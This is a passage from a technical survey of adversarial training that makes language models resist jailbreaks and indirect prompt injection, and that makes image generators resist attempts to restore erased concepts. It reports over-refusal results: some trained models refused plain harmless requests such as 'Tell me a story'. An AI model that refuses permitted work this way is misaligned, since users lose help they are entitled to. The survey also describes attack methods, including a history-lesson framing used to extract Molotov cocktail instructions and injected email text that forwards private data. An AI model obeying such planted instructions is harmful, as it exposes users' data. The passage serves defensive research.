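Suffix length mattered less against other kinds of attack. Training on 20-token suffixes reduced PAIR's success rate on Vicuna from 84% to 42%, while training on 50-token suffixes reduced it only to 55%. For two suffix attacks other than GCG, the correlation with length appeared on only some of the models. Fu and colleagues suggest that developers may need to train on several kinds of attack, as Mazeika and colleagues had concluded from R2D2.

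### How the costs grow with model size

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, measured both attack and defence by the computation each used. They mostly turned language models into classifiers, for tasks such as spotting spam, because classification errors are easy to define. Their models ranged from 7.6 million to about 14 billion parameters.

Increasing model size alone did not reliably improve robustness. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against one with 12 billion parameters. On spam, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one 50 times smaller. Mazeika and colleagues likewise found no link between size and robustness within families of chat models. Howe and colleagues did find a link in chat versions of Qwen2.5, and suspect that larger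 models benefit more from the safety training these versions had received.

Adversarial training made models of every size more robust. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked 200 examples with GCG, added them to a pool and trained the model on a mixture of attacked and ordinary text. On several tasks, five rounds lowered the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but they still took more computation to defend overall because each round required so much more.

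The defence also worked well against BEAST, a weaker attack that also adds tokens to the end of the prompt. When the attacker instead inserted tokens nine-tenths of the way through, large models kept most of their protection but small ones lost much of it. When the tokens came at the beginning, no model was reliably protected.

Howe and colleagues worked out how much computation an attacker needs for a 2% success rate as the defender trains for longer. On a logarithmic scale, the relationship was close to a straight line with a slope below 1. If the slope were 0.5, for example, and the defender doubled the training computation, the attacker would need only 1.4 times as much. For any one model, the attacker therefore gains an advantage if both sides double their computation. Larger models shifted the line in the defender's favour, so defence might eventually take less computation than attack,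 but this extrapolates beyond the models tested. The results also concern classifiers, and GCG makes adversarial training unusually computation-intensive. A training attack that needed less computation could change the slope.

### Prompt injection in deployed assistants

An assistant that reads email or web pages also takes in text written by strangers. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in that text, for example telling the assistant to forward the user's private messages. The user has asked for nothing harmful. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, describe how Google DeepMind tests and trains its Gemini models against this. They write the attacker's goal as

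x* = argmax_x E[ A( M(u, d, x), d ) ]

where u is the user's request, d is private data, x is the planted text and M(u, d, x) is the model's output. A equals 1 if that output contains a command that would send d to the attacker, and 0 otherwise. The attacker sees neither u nor d in advance, so one text has to work on average over many users.

The safe answer also differs from the one in jailbreak training, because the assistant should finish the user's task and ignore the planted instructions. Refusing everything doesn't count as a defence, since an attacker could then disable the assistant with a single email. Ordinary safety training doesn't solve the problem either, because "forward these messages" is an acceptable instruction when the user gives it.

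Google's team used what it learned from attacks on Gemini 2.0 to fine-tune Gemini 2.5 on adversarial data. Shi and colleagues report that such training can make a model harder to attack without noticeably reducing its performance on other tasks. Most image classifiers, by contrast, clearly lose accuracy when trained adversarially. However, Shi and colleagues use "adversarial training" to mean any training on adversarial data, and searching for the worst case at every step might reduce performance more. They also found that more capable models were sometimes easier to attack, since a model that follows instructions well may also follow those an attacker has planted.

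Attackers have beaten many published defences by adapting to each one. Shi and colleagues found that small changes to an attack defeated defences that had done well on a fixed set of tests. They consider adversarial training necessary but clearly insufficient, because nobody can list every possible attack. They recommend adding protections in the software around the model.

### Safeguards in July 2026

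In July 2026, the non-profit research group FAR.AI compared four leading commercial systems (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, *AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). It assembled attacks from known techniques, 1,000 at random and 500 with an expert's guidance, and tried them on requests for help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one of these areas. The last column gives the estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak by random search, for an attacker with the same tools. The figures for the two strongest systems are lower limits from FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

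| System | Universal jailbreaks, random | Universal jailbreaks, expert | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

These scores are for whole systems, not just the models. Companies that host their own models can add filters for prompts and answers, and monitors that check the model's reasoning or internal activations. Timm and colleagues credit the two strongest results to more than a year of work on such layers, so the table cannot show how much adversarial training contributed. Filters can also involve adversarial training, because they are classifiers that developers can train on attacks, as Ziegler and colleagues did.

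Expert-guided attacks found ten universal jailbreaks for biological requests on the earlier Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four areas tested, they found about as many on Grok 4.5 as on Grok 4.3, or more.

This comparison used only attacks fixed in advance. Timm and colleagues left out methods that query a system repeatedly and adjust to its replies, because running them on every request would have cost too much. They note that these methods can be especially effective against the most robust systems, where fixed attacks stop making progress. The zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are therefore weak evidence of how either system would hold up against an attacker who adapts.

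## Language models trained on perturbed embeddings and activations

R2D2 spends most of its training time searching for token swaps, yet the trained model still fails on fluent prompts that the search never produces. If the attacker can change embeddings or latent activations instead, PGD works much as it does on images. Users can't make these changes by typing. Developers simulate the attacker only during training, expecting that a model that withstands these changes will also withstand harmful prompts.

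### Relaxed adversarial training

In 2019, before today's chat assistants, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano suggested a way to make the attacker's search easier. He considered a capable model that behaves well throughout training but fails badly on some rare input. Training against that failure normally requires an attacker to produce the input, which may be impossible. For example, the model might misbehave only after reading convincing news from ten years in the future, which nobody can write today but anyone can easily describe. Christiano proposed that the attacker supply only a description of a class of inputs, called a pseudo-input, and that training penalise the model accordingly.

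Evan Hubinger expanded the proposal later that year in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*. He adopted Christiano's notion of acceptable behaviour, under which a model is good enough if it always behaves acceptably and earns a high reward on average. Ordinary training can achieve the high average reward, so the attacker only has to look for unacceptable behaviour.

Perturbing activations also relaxes the search, because the attacker no longer has to find any text. A prompt affects a model's answer only through the activations it causes, so if a prompt leads to a harmful answer, some pattern of activations does too. An attacker who sets activations directly may find that pattern without finding the prompt. A model that behaved well on every pattern a prompt can cause would behave well on every prompt, but each method below covers only a small region around the activations of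 known prompts. Whether it protects against new attacks depends on how closely the activations they cause resemble those in the region.

### Attacks on embeddings

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, perturb the embedding of every token in a harmful request x. The attacker wants the model to begin its answer with a harmful text t, and repeats the step

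δ ← δ + α · sign(∇ log p_θ(t | x + δ))

ten times. Here x + δ stands for the request's embeddings plus the perturbation, and the ℓ2 size of the change to each token's embedding may not exceed ε. They set ε to between 5% and 10% of the average size of an embedding, depending on the model.

Their first method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), then minimises

E[ −log p_θ(r | x + δ) + log p_θ(t | x + δ) ] + E[ −log p_θ(y | x) ]

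where r is a fixed refusal and the last term is the ordinary loss on harmless conversations. The objective is close to R2D2's, but R2D2 pushes the model away from t with −log(1 − p), which is almost flat once p is small. The term log p keeps falling, from −4.6 at p = 0.01 to −9.2 at p = 0.0001, so training could go on lowering it at the expense of everything else. Xhonneux and colleagues prevent this with a cut-off beyond which the gradient shrinks to a thousandth of its size. They also tried R2D2's term but could not find a model that was both robust and useful.

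Their second method, CAPO, needs no harmless conversations. It compares the trained model under attack with the original model p₀, which sees the request without an attack:

h = log[ p_θ(r | x + δ) / p₀(r | x) ] − log[ p_θ(t | x + δ) / p₀(t | x) ]

The loss is (h − 1/(2β))². With β = 0.25, the target for h is 2, which means the odds of the refusal over the harmful answer should be e², or about 7.4, times those in the original model. The loss also rises when h exceeds the target, which helps keep training from changing the model more than necessary. A smaller β sets a higher target, and in tests on the small model Gemma it made the model more robust but less useful.

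R2D2 needs 2,570 forward and backward passes for each adversarial example, compared with 20 for CAT and CAPO. Over a whole training run, CAPO used about 553,000 passes and R2D2 used about 166 million, 299 times as many.

Training on embedding attacks also protected against text attacks. On 40 harmful requests, PAIR succeeded 40% of the time against the R2D2 model and 10% against Zephyr trained with CAT. Phi-3-mini trained with CAPO withstood every GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR attempt. However, PAIR still often succeeded against Phi-3-mini and Mistral trained with CAT. Fine-tuning Gemma in the same way but without the attack gave no protection, so the perturbations were necessary. A single attack step worked about as well as ten, without the sudden collapse that FGSM training can cause in image classifiers.

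Xhonneux and colleagues also found that earlier tests had hidden a tendency to refuse harmless requests. Most tests of usefulness leave out the chat template, the formatting that marks a message as coming from a user, whereas safety tests include it. With the template, the R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?" It also agreed to explain how to build a bomb when asked politely. The harmful requests in its training data were mostly blunt commands, and it had apparently learned to refuse requests phrased that way, even harmless ones. CAT and CAPO models refused far fewer harmless commands, but Xhonneux and colleagues noticed the same sensitivity to phrasing when chatting with these models.

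### Attacks on activations

Latent adversarial training (LAT) moves the attack deeper into the network. Szegedy and colleagues had perturbed hidden layers in 2013, and Casper and colleagues applied the idea to language models in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024). Suppose f turns a prompt into activations at some layer and g turns those activations into an output. Untargeted LAT solves

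min_θ E[ max_‖δ‖≤ε L( g(f(x) + δ), y ) ]

This is the objective of Mądry and colleagues, but it perturbs activations instead of pixels. The attacker only tries to make the correct answer y less likely. That goal is broad for a language model, because a perturbation can meet it by producing either gibberish or bomb-making instructions.

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, give the attacker a specific bad answer to aim for. In their targeted LAT, the attacker chooses δ to minimise

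−log p(t | f(x) + δ) − log(1 − p(r | f(x) + δ))

and the defender updates θ to minimise the same expression with the two answers swapped:

−log p(r | f(x) + δ) − log(1 − p(t | f(x) + δ)) + benign loss

If t and r were the only possible answers, lowering one expression would always raise the other, and this would be a true min-max problem. A real model can give many other answers, so the problem is only approximately min-max, as in R2D2.

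The perturbations are added to the residual stream, a vector for each token that every layer reads and adds to. Sheshadri and colleagues perturb it only at the prompt's tokens, because the attacker and defender train on different answers. They found that attacking several layers usually worked better than attacking one, and settled on four layers spread through the network, such as 8, 16, 24 and 30. Each layer has its own ℓ2 limit, which they chose by trying different values.

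The benign loss always uses unperturbed activations. For Llama 2, it was the ordinary loss on a public set of harmless conversations. For Llama 3, it was the KL divergence between the answer probabilities of the original and trained models, which is zero if the two agree. The KL loss generally worked better. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest it helps when the original model's answers are better than the dataset's.

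### Jailbreak results

Sheshadri and colleagues combined latent attacks with embedding attacks in the same training run. They tested the result on plain harmful requests and five kinds of jailbreak. A prefilling attack writes the first words of the model's answer. AutoPrompt, like GCG, searches for tokens. The many-shot attack, here combined with GCG, fills the prompt with examples of an assistant complying. The table shows success rates on Llama 3 8B. The "refusal training" entry uses the same losses without any attack.

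| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | Embedding and latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

The training lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 63.8% to 61.3%, and the model still complied with 99.8% of harmless requests. Untargeted LAT reduced general performance less and was about as robust against most attacks, but it was much weaker against prefilling and GCG.

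On Llama 2 7B, the combined training matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure, with over 700 times fewer forward and backward passes and about 36 times fewer GPU hours. Training against embedding attacks alone reduced PAIR's success rate to 3.0%, compared with 6.5% for R2D2 and 17.7% for the original model, so not all of the gain came from attacking the activations.

The measured success rates depend heavily on the grader. Sheshadri and colleagues read some of the answers that their automatic grader had marked as successful attacks, and estimated that in some cases most were false alarms. PAIR's success rate on the original Llama 3 was 8.9% under their grader but 54.0% under HarmBench's. The ranking of the methods was similar under both graders.

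They also tried to jailbreak the trained Llama 3 by hand, which was difficult but possible. One successful prompt mentioned a school lesson on twentieth-century history, asked about the history of Molotov cocktails and then asked how to make one. It contained no strange tokens and needed no optimisation.

### Adding text attacks and emphasising hard examples

*MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025) combines perturbed embeddings with changes to the text, such as paraphrases of the harmful request. The attacker still maximises the probability of the harmful answer, but can use both kinds of change. Training takes about as long as with CAT. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026) tested published MixAT models in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*. On Zephyr, plain requests, human-written jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG succeeded 1.25% of the time on average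 against MixAT, compared with 5% against the published CAT model. On Llama 3 8B, the average against MixAT was 3.1%, and every success came from GCG.

The same study introduces WARDEN, which leaves the attack alone and changes how training combines the losses. CAT, CAPO and MixAT average the loss over all examples, so a few dangerous failures can disappear among many easy cases. WARDEN minimises the loss under the worst reweighting of the examples within a set distance of equal weights. With KL divergence as the distance, this becomes

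λη + (λ + κ) · log E[ exp( L / (λ + κ) ) ]

where η limits the reweighting and κ is a constant that keeps the calculation stable. Each example's weight is proportional to exp(L/(λ + κ)). If two examples have losses of 1 and 3, they receive weights of 45% and 55% when λ + κ is 10, but 12% and 88% when it is 1. WARDEN either learns λ together with the model or calculates the best value for each batch.

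The table shows the average success rate of the four attacks and the share of harmless requests that each model answered. Where WARDEN had two versions, the table lists the more robust one.

| Model and method | Attacks, without WARDEN | Attacks, with WARDEN | Harmless requests, without | Harmless requests, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B, CAPO | 22.6% | 12.1% | 97.5% | 47.5% |
| Zephyr 7B, MixAT | 1.3% | 0.0% | 97.5% | 100% |
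| Mistral 7B, CAT | 10.0% | 5.6% | 100% | 95% |
| Mistral 7B, CAPO | 44.1% | 20.6% | 97.5% | 95% |
| Llama 3 8B, CAT | 6.3% | 0.0% | 100% | 65% |
| Llama 3 8B, MixAT | 3.1% | 1.3% | 90% | 100% |

Mistral trained with CAPO shows the clearest benefit. Calculating λ for each batch mattered there, since the attack success rate was 36.9% when λ was learned and 53.6% when it was fixed at 5. Two of the other gains came with a sharp rise in refusals of harmless requests. The smallest gains mean little because the test had only 40 harmful requests. MixAT's 1.3% on Zephyr corresponds to a single request under each of two attacks. Chance differences between training runs can be just as large. The published CAT version of Llama 3 averaged 1.25%, but Zhang and colleagues got 6.25% when they retrained it with the public code.

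### Why embedding attacks might protect against text

It is not obvious that training on small changes to embeddings should help against jailbreaks. CAT limits the changes to 0.05 to 0.1 times the average embedding length. Two tokens with embeddings of that length at right angles to each other are about 1.4 times that length apart, so the attacker can't come close to turning one into the other. A jailbreak that adds 20 tokens or rewrites the whole request lies far outside the perturbation set.

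Fu and Wang (2026) offer an explanation in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*. They take the simplified transformer in which Fu and colleagues had studied suffix length, which reads N worked examples, and add an embedding matrix W that transforms each example first. In training, the attacker perturbs the embeddings by up to ε. Later, a different attacker changes M of the original examples by up to ρ each. Fu and Wang prove that the error under this second attack is at most a constant plus a term proportional to

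(1 + Mρ²/N²) · Σσᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴)

The σᵢ are the singular values of W, the factors by which W stretches inputs along its main directions, and σ_min is the smallest. Training with a larger ε lowers this term, so perturbing embeddings can protect against changes to the original input.

The bound also depends on the singular values of W. If there are two, both equal to 1, and ε = 1, the fraction is 2/2 = 1. If they are 2 and 0.5 instead, it is about 16.1/1.06, or 15. The bound is therefore lowest when W stretches all directions about equally. This might matter partly because a small change to the input becomes large along a strongly stretched direction.

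This model is much simpler than a chat assistant. The proof concerns linear regression, and it replaces the training loss with an upper bound that is easier to minimise. Training also determines W, so a larger ε may change the singular values too, and the formula alone does not determine the resulting effect on the error. Fu and Wang support the analogy by noting that language models also use a matrix to turn tokens into embeddings.

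They then tested the idea on real models with ER-CAT, which adds a penalty on the spread of the singular values to CAT's loss. The table compares ER-CAT with CAT. The win rate is the share of ordinary instructions on which a judging model preferred the tested model's answer to one from an older OpenAI model.

| Model | Win rate, original | Win rate, CAT | Win rate, ER-CAT | GCG success, original | GCG success, CAT | GCG success, ER-CAT |
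|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 76.9% | 36.7% | 65.1% | 84.6% | 12.6% | 16.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 91.0% | 15.8% | 29.1% | 74.6% | 7.4% | 7.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 86.7% | 67.5% | 65.8% | 41.0% | 23.6% | 15.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.0% | 45.7% | 29.7% | 11.2% | 3.4% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91.1% | 77.1% | 74.1% | 71.2% | 20.6% | 16.8% |
| Gemma 2B | 64.0% | 41.8% | 40.4% | 41.8% | 18.0% | 16.0% |

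Fu and Wang conclude that ER-CAT gives a better balance between robustness and usefulness. It does on Vicuna and Llama 2, but on Llama 3.1 it loses 16 points of win rate and gains one point of protection against GCG. The two methods also weight the adversarial loss differently, at 0.5 for CAT and 0.1 for ER-CAT, and the lower weight could by itself preserve usefulness. Varying the strength of the new penalty between 0.2 and 1.0 made no consistent difference. The published comparison has no run with the lower weight but without the penalty, so these experiments do not show whether the singular values matter.

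### Cheaper latent training

Although LAT avoids token search, the attack still dominates its cost. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, estimate that eight PGD steps account for about two-thirds of the computation. They reduce the work on both sides. The defender leaves the model's own parameters alone and trains a small correction to the activations h at one layer:

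h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

R has only a few rows, so the correction can change h in only a few directions. The attacker computes its perturbations on a smaller copy of the model, which leaves out a quarter of the units in the feed-forward blocks (the parts of each layer that process each token separately). The copy keeps the units with the largest product of activation and gradient, since these influence the loss most.

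On average, this used 29.6% less computation per training step than ordinary LAT and trained a number of parameters equal to only 0.0118% of the model's total, but the resulting models were somewhat less robust. He and colleagues tested language models they had turned into classifiers. When a Llama model sorted film reviews into positive and negative, GCG attacks succeeded 97% of the time without a defence, 2% after ordinary LAT and 15% after the lower-compute version. On a smaller Qwen model, random suffixes succeeded 38% of the time against the lower-compute version and 6% against ordinary LAT.

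The defence depended on which units were removed. On a model with 1.4 billion parameters, removing a quarter of the units by this rule raised GCG's success rate from 26% to 33%. Removing a quarter at random raised it to 95%, because perturbations computed on the damaged copy no longer worked on the full model, so training on them had little effect. Correcting only the last token left a success rate of 61%, compared with 26% for the last 20 tokens, because later layers carry information from the other attacked tokens into the last one. He and colleagues have not yet tested the method on models that write open-ended answers.

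### Training how a model represents a request

In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, Easley and Farquhar (2025) object that an ℓ2 limit on perturbations treats every direction in activation space alike, and they see no reason to assume that the resulting ball contains all the harmful patterns. Their method, LIRA, uses pairs of requests instead of a ball. It trains the model to represent a disguised harmful request in the same way as an undisguised version that it already refuses. For each pair, the loss is the KL divergence between the original model's response to the undisguised version and the trained model's response to the disguised one. A second term keeps the model's behaviour on the undisguised version unchanged.

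With an ordinary update, the model could still recognise the harmful request as before and learn to change its behaviour only when it starts to answer. LIRA therefore blocks parameter updates that come directly from the response-token positions, so most of the learning has to happen where the model reads the request.

An adversarial version, AdLIRA, alternates between two phases. It first trains the middle third of the layers to remove the harmful behaviour. It then freezes them and trains the first third to bring the behaviour back, so the first third must learn representations that the middle third does not yet neutralise. Because the attacker changes parameters instead of adding δ, it can only produce activations that some version of the early layers would compute from real text.

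Easley and Farquhar tested Gemma 2 9B against PEZ, a gradient attack that rounds its perturbed embeddings to actual tokens. PEZ controlled 60 tokens and succeeded 57.1% of the time against the original model, 19.0% after LIRA and 1.5% after AdLIRA. The AdLIRA model refused none of the harmless test requests. A stronger attack that could set the embeddings freely succeeded 49.2% of the time against the AdLIRA model and 95.3% against the original. The main comparison does not include targeted LAT, so it can't show whether removing the ball caused the improvement. Easley and Farquhar acknowledge that the search can find only what gradient descent can reach, and that LIRA does not stop an attacker who can fine-tune the model.

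### Where the premise is weakest

Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so a ball of radius ε includes patterns that no text would cause and may exclude some that text causes easily. Training on patterns that text can't cause can waste capacity or make the model refuse too much, while missing patterns that it can cause leaves the model vulnerable to jailbreaks. Sheshadri and colleagues call the ball "arguably unnatural" for this reason. When they rescaled the perturbations to match the natural variation in an unlearning experiment, the model unlearned less but kept more of its general ability. They write that their results "support but do not yet confirm" the idea that LAT removes the internal mechanisms behind harmful behaviour.

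Xhonneux and colleagues offer evidence that robustness to embedding attacks carries over to real text. Across several Gemma models, the loss under embedding attacks and the loss under GCG, a text attack, had a correlation of 0.99. However, the models were all trained by the same method, and the reported p-value of 0.0075 suggests there were only four of them. GCG is also the attack most like theirs, because both follow the gradient through the embeddings.

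Results against fluent prompts are less consistent. Le, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) retested both methods in *Latent Personality Alignment*. On Llama 2, CAT raised PAIR's success rate from 15% to 37%, but Fu and Wang's version of CAT had lowered it from 24% to 13%. In the retest, PAIR and TAP succeeded at most 1% of the time against LAT.

That robustness came with losses in performance that Sheshadri and colleagues had not found. In the retest, the LAT version of Llama 2 answered 13% of harmless requests, compared with 78% for the original model, and its accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 24.4% to 7.7%. Sheshadri and colleagues had reported that the model complied with 96.2% of harmless requests. The two teams used different requests, and Le and colleagues list a safety-focused system prompt for LAT, which may have made refusals more common. The disagreement was smaller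 for Llama 3, whose LAT version answered 92% of harmless requests. Its mathematics score still fell from 75.4% to 45.8%, a loss that had not shown up in the MMLU results.

The theory doesn't specify a value for ε, which is part of the difficulty. Xhonneux and colleagues trained seven Gemma models with different values of ε and β. The results ranged from a robust model that was no longer useful to one that was slightly more useful and less robust than the original. They expect a more thorough search to find better compromises. Sheshadri and colleagues likewise found that the dataset, the layers and the size of the perturbation all strongly influenced the results, and they suggest that developers will want different balances for different uses.

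Le and colleagues tried to preserve the model's usefulness by changing what it learns under attack. They kept the latent perturbations but replaced harmful requests with 66 statements about personality. The model learned to agree with statements such as "I choose words with care" and to disagree with others that expressed malice or flattery. On Llama 3, this reduced PAIR's success rate from 25% to 3% and left the mathematics score almost unchanged, at 73.7%. On Llama 2, it reduced GCG's success rate only from 40% to 34%. The method also did not solve over-refusal. It refused 97.3% of a set of harmless prompts written to sound dangerous, compared with 99.6% for LAT.

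## Erasing concepts from image generators

An image generator normally produces a picture for every prompt instead of refusing, so its developers try to stop it from drawing certain things, such as nudity or a living artist's style. They can filter the training data and train a new model. The developers of Stable Diffusion, an openly published text-to-image model, did this for version 2.0, which took 150,000 GPU-hours. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) tested version 2.0 on 4,703 prompts and still got 417 images with exposed body parts, compared with 796 from version 1.4. Developers can also add a filter that blocks finished pictures, but anyone who downloads the model can switch it off. Concept erasure instead fine-tunes the trained model so that it no longer draws the concept.

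### Erasure without an attacker

Gandikota and colleagues called their method Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD). It aims for a model that produces each image x with probability

P_θ(x) ∝ P₀(x) / P₀(c | x)^η

Here P₀ is the original model's distribution, P₀(c | x) is the probability that x shows the concept c, and η sets the strength of the erasure. With η = 1, an image that shows the concept with probability 0.9 becomes 90 times rarer relative to one with probability 0.01.

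By Bayes' rule, P₀(c | x) is proportional to P₀(x | c)/P₀(x), so the original model can supply everything the formula needs. A diffusion model's noise prediction is also, apart from a scaling factor, the gradient of the log probability. The formula therefore turns into a target for the noise prediction:

target(c) = ε₀(xₜ, ∅) − η · [ ε₀(xₜ, c) − ε₀(xₜ, ∅) ]

where ε₀ is the original model's prediction and ∅ is an empty prompt. ESD minimises the squared distance between the new model's prediction ε_θ(xₜ, c) and this target. The difference in brackets is the effect of the concept's name on the prediction. Image generators normally exaggerate this effect to make pictures match their prompts, whereas ESD reverses it. If one value of the prediction is 0.2 with an empty prompt and 0.5 with the concept's name, the target with η = 1 is −0.1.

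Training needs no existing pictures, because the model generates its own partly denoised images from the concept's name. To erase an artist's style, Gandikota and colleagues recommend training only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt influences the picture. To erase nudity, which can appear even when the prompt doesn't mention it, they recommend training the other layers of the image network, known as a U-Net.

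*Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, which introduced ESD, states that the erasure "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights". However, the loss covers only the prompt c, which names the concept, and many other prompts can lead to the same pictures. In *AEGIS*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found that erasing "nudity" with ESD also changed the model's predictions for "naked" but had little effect on those for "sexual" and "erotic". About 20% of ordinary test prompts still produced nudity.

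An attacker can search for such prompts with gradients. UnlearnDiffAtk, the attack that most of these studies use, optimises a few extra tokens in the prompt. *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that the attack succeeded on 73% of test prompts against a Stable Diffusion model from which ESD had erased nudity. ESD is still a common baseline, and *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) adapts it to newer generators that predict a velocity instead of noise.

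### AdvUnlearn

Zhang and colleagues added an attacker to ESD and called the result AdvUnlearn. The attacker looks for a prompt c* that makes the erased model behave as the original did when given the concept's name:

c* = argmin_c′∈S E ‖ ε_θ(xₜ, c′) − ε₀(xₜ, c) ‖²

The defender then applies the ESD loss to c* instead of c, and adds a term for ordinary prompts r:

min_θ ESD(θ, c*) + γ · E ‖ ε_θ(xₜ, r) − ε₀(xₜ, r) ‖²

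As in most jailbreak training, the attacker and defender optimise different quantities, so this is a two-level problem and not a true min-max problem. Each of the 1,000 training iterations works as follows:

1. Put one extra token embedding, with random values, in front of the concept's name.
2. Take 30 gradient steps on that embedding to lower the attacker's loss.
3. Draw five prompts at random from the retain set.
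4. Update the model once on the combined loss.

The retain set contains 243 prompts of the form "a photo of [object class]". A language model removed any related to the erased concept. Zhang and colleagues took the idea from the use of unlabelled images in training robust classifiers. The prompts need no accompanying pictures because the original model's predictions serve as the targets.

They also trained the text encoder instead of the U-Net, because the encoder has fewer parameters and other generators built on the same encoder can reuse it. The table shows how these choices affected the erasure of nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4. A lower FID means better pictures.

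| Method | Part trained | Retain set | Attack success | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | None | No | 100% | 16.7 |
| ESD | U-Net | No | 73.2% | 18.2 |
| ESD with adversarial training | U-Net | No | 43.5% | 26.5 |
| AdvUnlearn | U-Net | Yes | 64.8% | 19.9 |
| ESD | Text encoder | No | 3.5% | 59.1 |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | Yes | 21.1% | 19.3 |
| AdvUnlearn, one attack step | Text encoder | Yes | 28.9% | 19.9 |

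On the U-Net, adversarial training lowered attack success by 30 percentage points but made the images much worse. Adding a retain set restored most of the quality but lost most of the robustness. Only adversarial training of the text encoder gave good results on both measures. The model with the lowest attack success in the table, 3.5%, produces poor images for any prompt, so its score is weak evidence of robustness.

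FID also doesn't measure all of the damage. Zhang and colleagues used the CLIP score to measure how well pictures matched their prompts. It fell from 0.311 for the original model to 0.290 for AdvUnlearn, compared with 0.302 for ESD on the U-Net.

Using a single attack step, as in fast adversarial training of classifiers, reduced the time per iteration from 79 seconds to 12. Over 1,000 iterations, this shortens training from about 22 hours to a little over three.

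AdvUnlearn did better on narrower concepts. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded on 2% of prompts after AdvUnlearn erased Van Gogh's style and 6% after it erased churches, compared with 36% and 60% for ESD. Training only the encoder's first layer was enough for these concepts, whereas training more layers kept improving robustness for nudity.

It is less clear how much of the final result comes from the attacker, because the main ablation has no model whose text encoder was trained with the retain set but without attacks. In *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*, Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026) trained a text encoder with neither. Their method, HiRM, updates only the encoder's first block so that the final block's output for the erased concept moves towards a random vector or a harmless meaning. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded against the two versions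 23% and 19% of the time, compared with 75% against ESD and 78% against the original model in the same test. The test conditions differed from those of Zhang and colleagues, but the result suggests that the choice to train the text encoder accounts for much of AdvUnlearn's advantage.

Zhang and colleagues moved their trained encoder into other generators without further training. Attack success fell from 96% to 16% on Stable Diffusion 1.5, but only from 90% to 61% on a more heavily modified model called DreamShaper. Because encoders can be swapped, a user can also remove the defence from a published model by putting the original encoder back.

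### Other ways to use an attacker

Receler, RACE and STEREO also train against attacks but work on the image network. Receler trains small add-on modules inside the U-Net against adversarial prompts and, according to *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025), uses a penalty to keep the erasure local to the concept. RACE reduces the computation needed for the attack by using a single random noise sample. STEREO first collects strong adversarial prompts and then erases them all in one round of fine-tuning.

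*Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Yin, Tian and colleagues, 2025) compares these methods with AdvUnlearn and the paper's own method, S-GRACE. The table shows the results for nudity. Textual inversion is an attack that learns a new token embedding from pictures of the concept, whereas UnlearnDiffAtk has to find actual tokens. A dash means no result was given.

| Method | Ordinary prompts | UnlearnDiffAtk | Textual inversion | FID | Training time |
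|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.0% | 80.0% | – | 14.4 | 40 min |
| AdvUnlearn | 7.8% | 21.1% | 57.8% | 15.0 | 1,170 min |
| RACE | 5.0% | 47.0% | 71.1% | 16.1 | 72 min |
| Receler | 26.8% | 42.3% | – | 14.1 | 90 min |
| STEREO | 3.5% | 31.0% | 5.6% | 15.7 | 40 min |
| S-GRACE | 2.1% | 12.7% | 59.9% | 15.0 | 4 min |

Here too, the methods protect best against attacks like those used in training. STEREO, the only one that withstands textual inversion, uses textual inversion to find its training attacks. AdvUnlearn and S-GRACE do better against UnlearnDiffAtk, which adds tokens to the front of the prompt, much like their own training attacks.

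The exact figures depend on the test. Li and colleagues report 14% instead of 31% for STEREO under UnlearnDiffAtk, and 65% instead of 42% for Receler.

#### Too few noise samples

Yin and colleagues trace part of the weakness to how these methods estimate the attacker's loss. That loss is an average over random noise and time steps, and computing it accurately at every attack step would take too long. AdvUnlearn draws one new sample per step, while RACE keeps the same sample throughout the attack. The attacker may then find an embedding that suits those few samples but doesn't reliably produce the concept.

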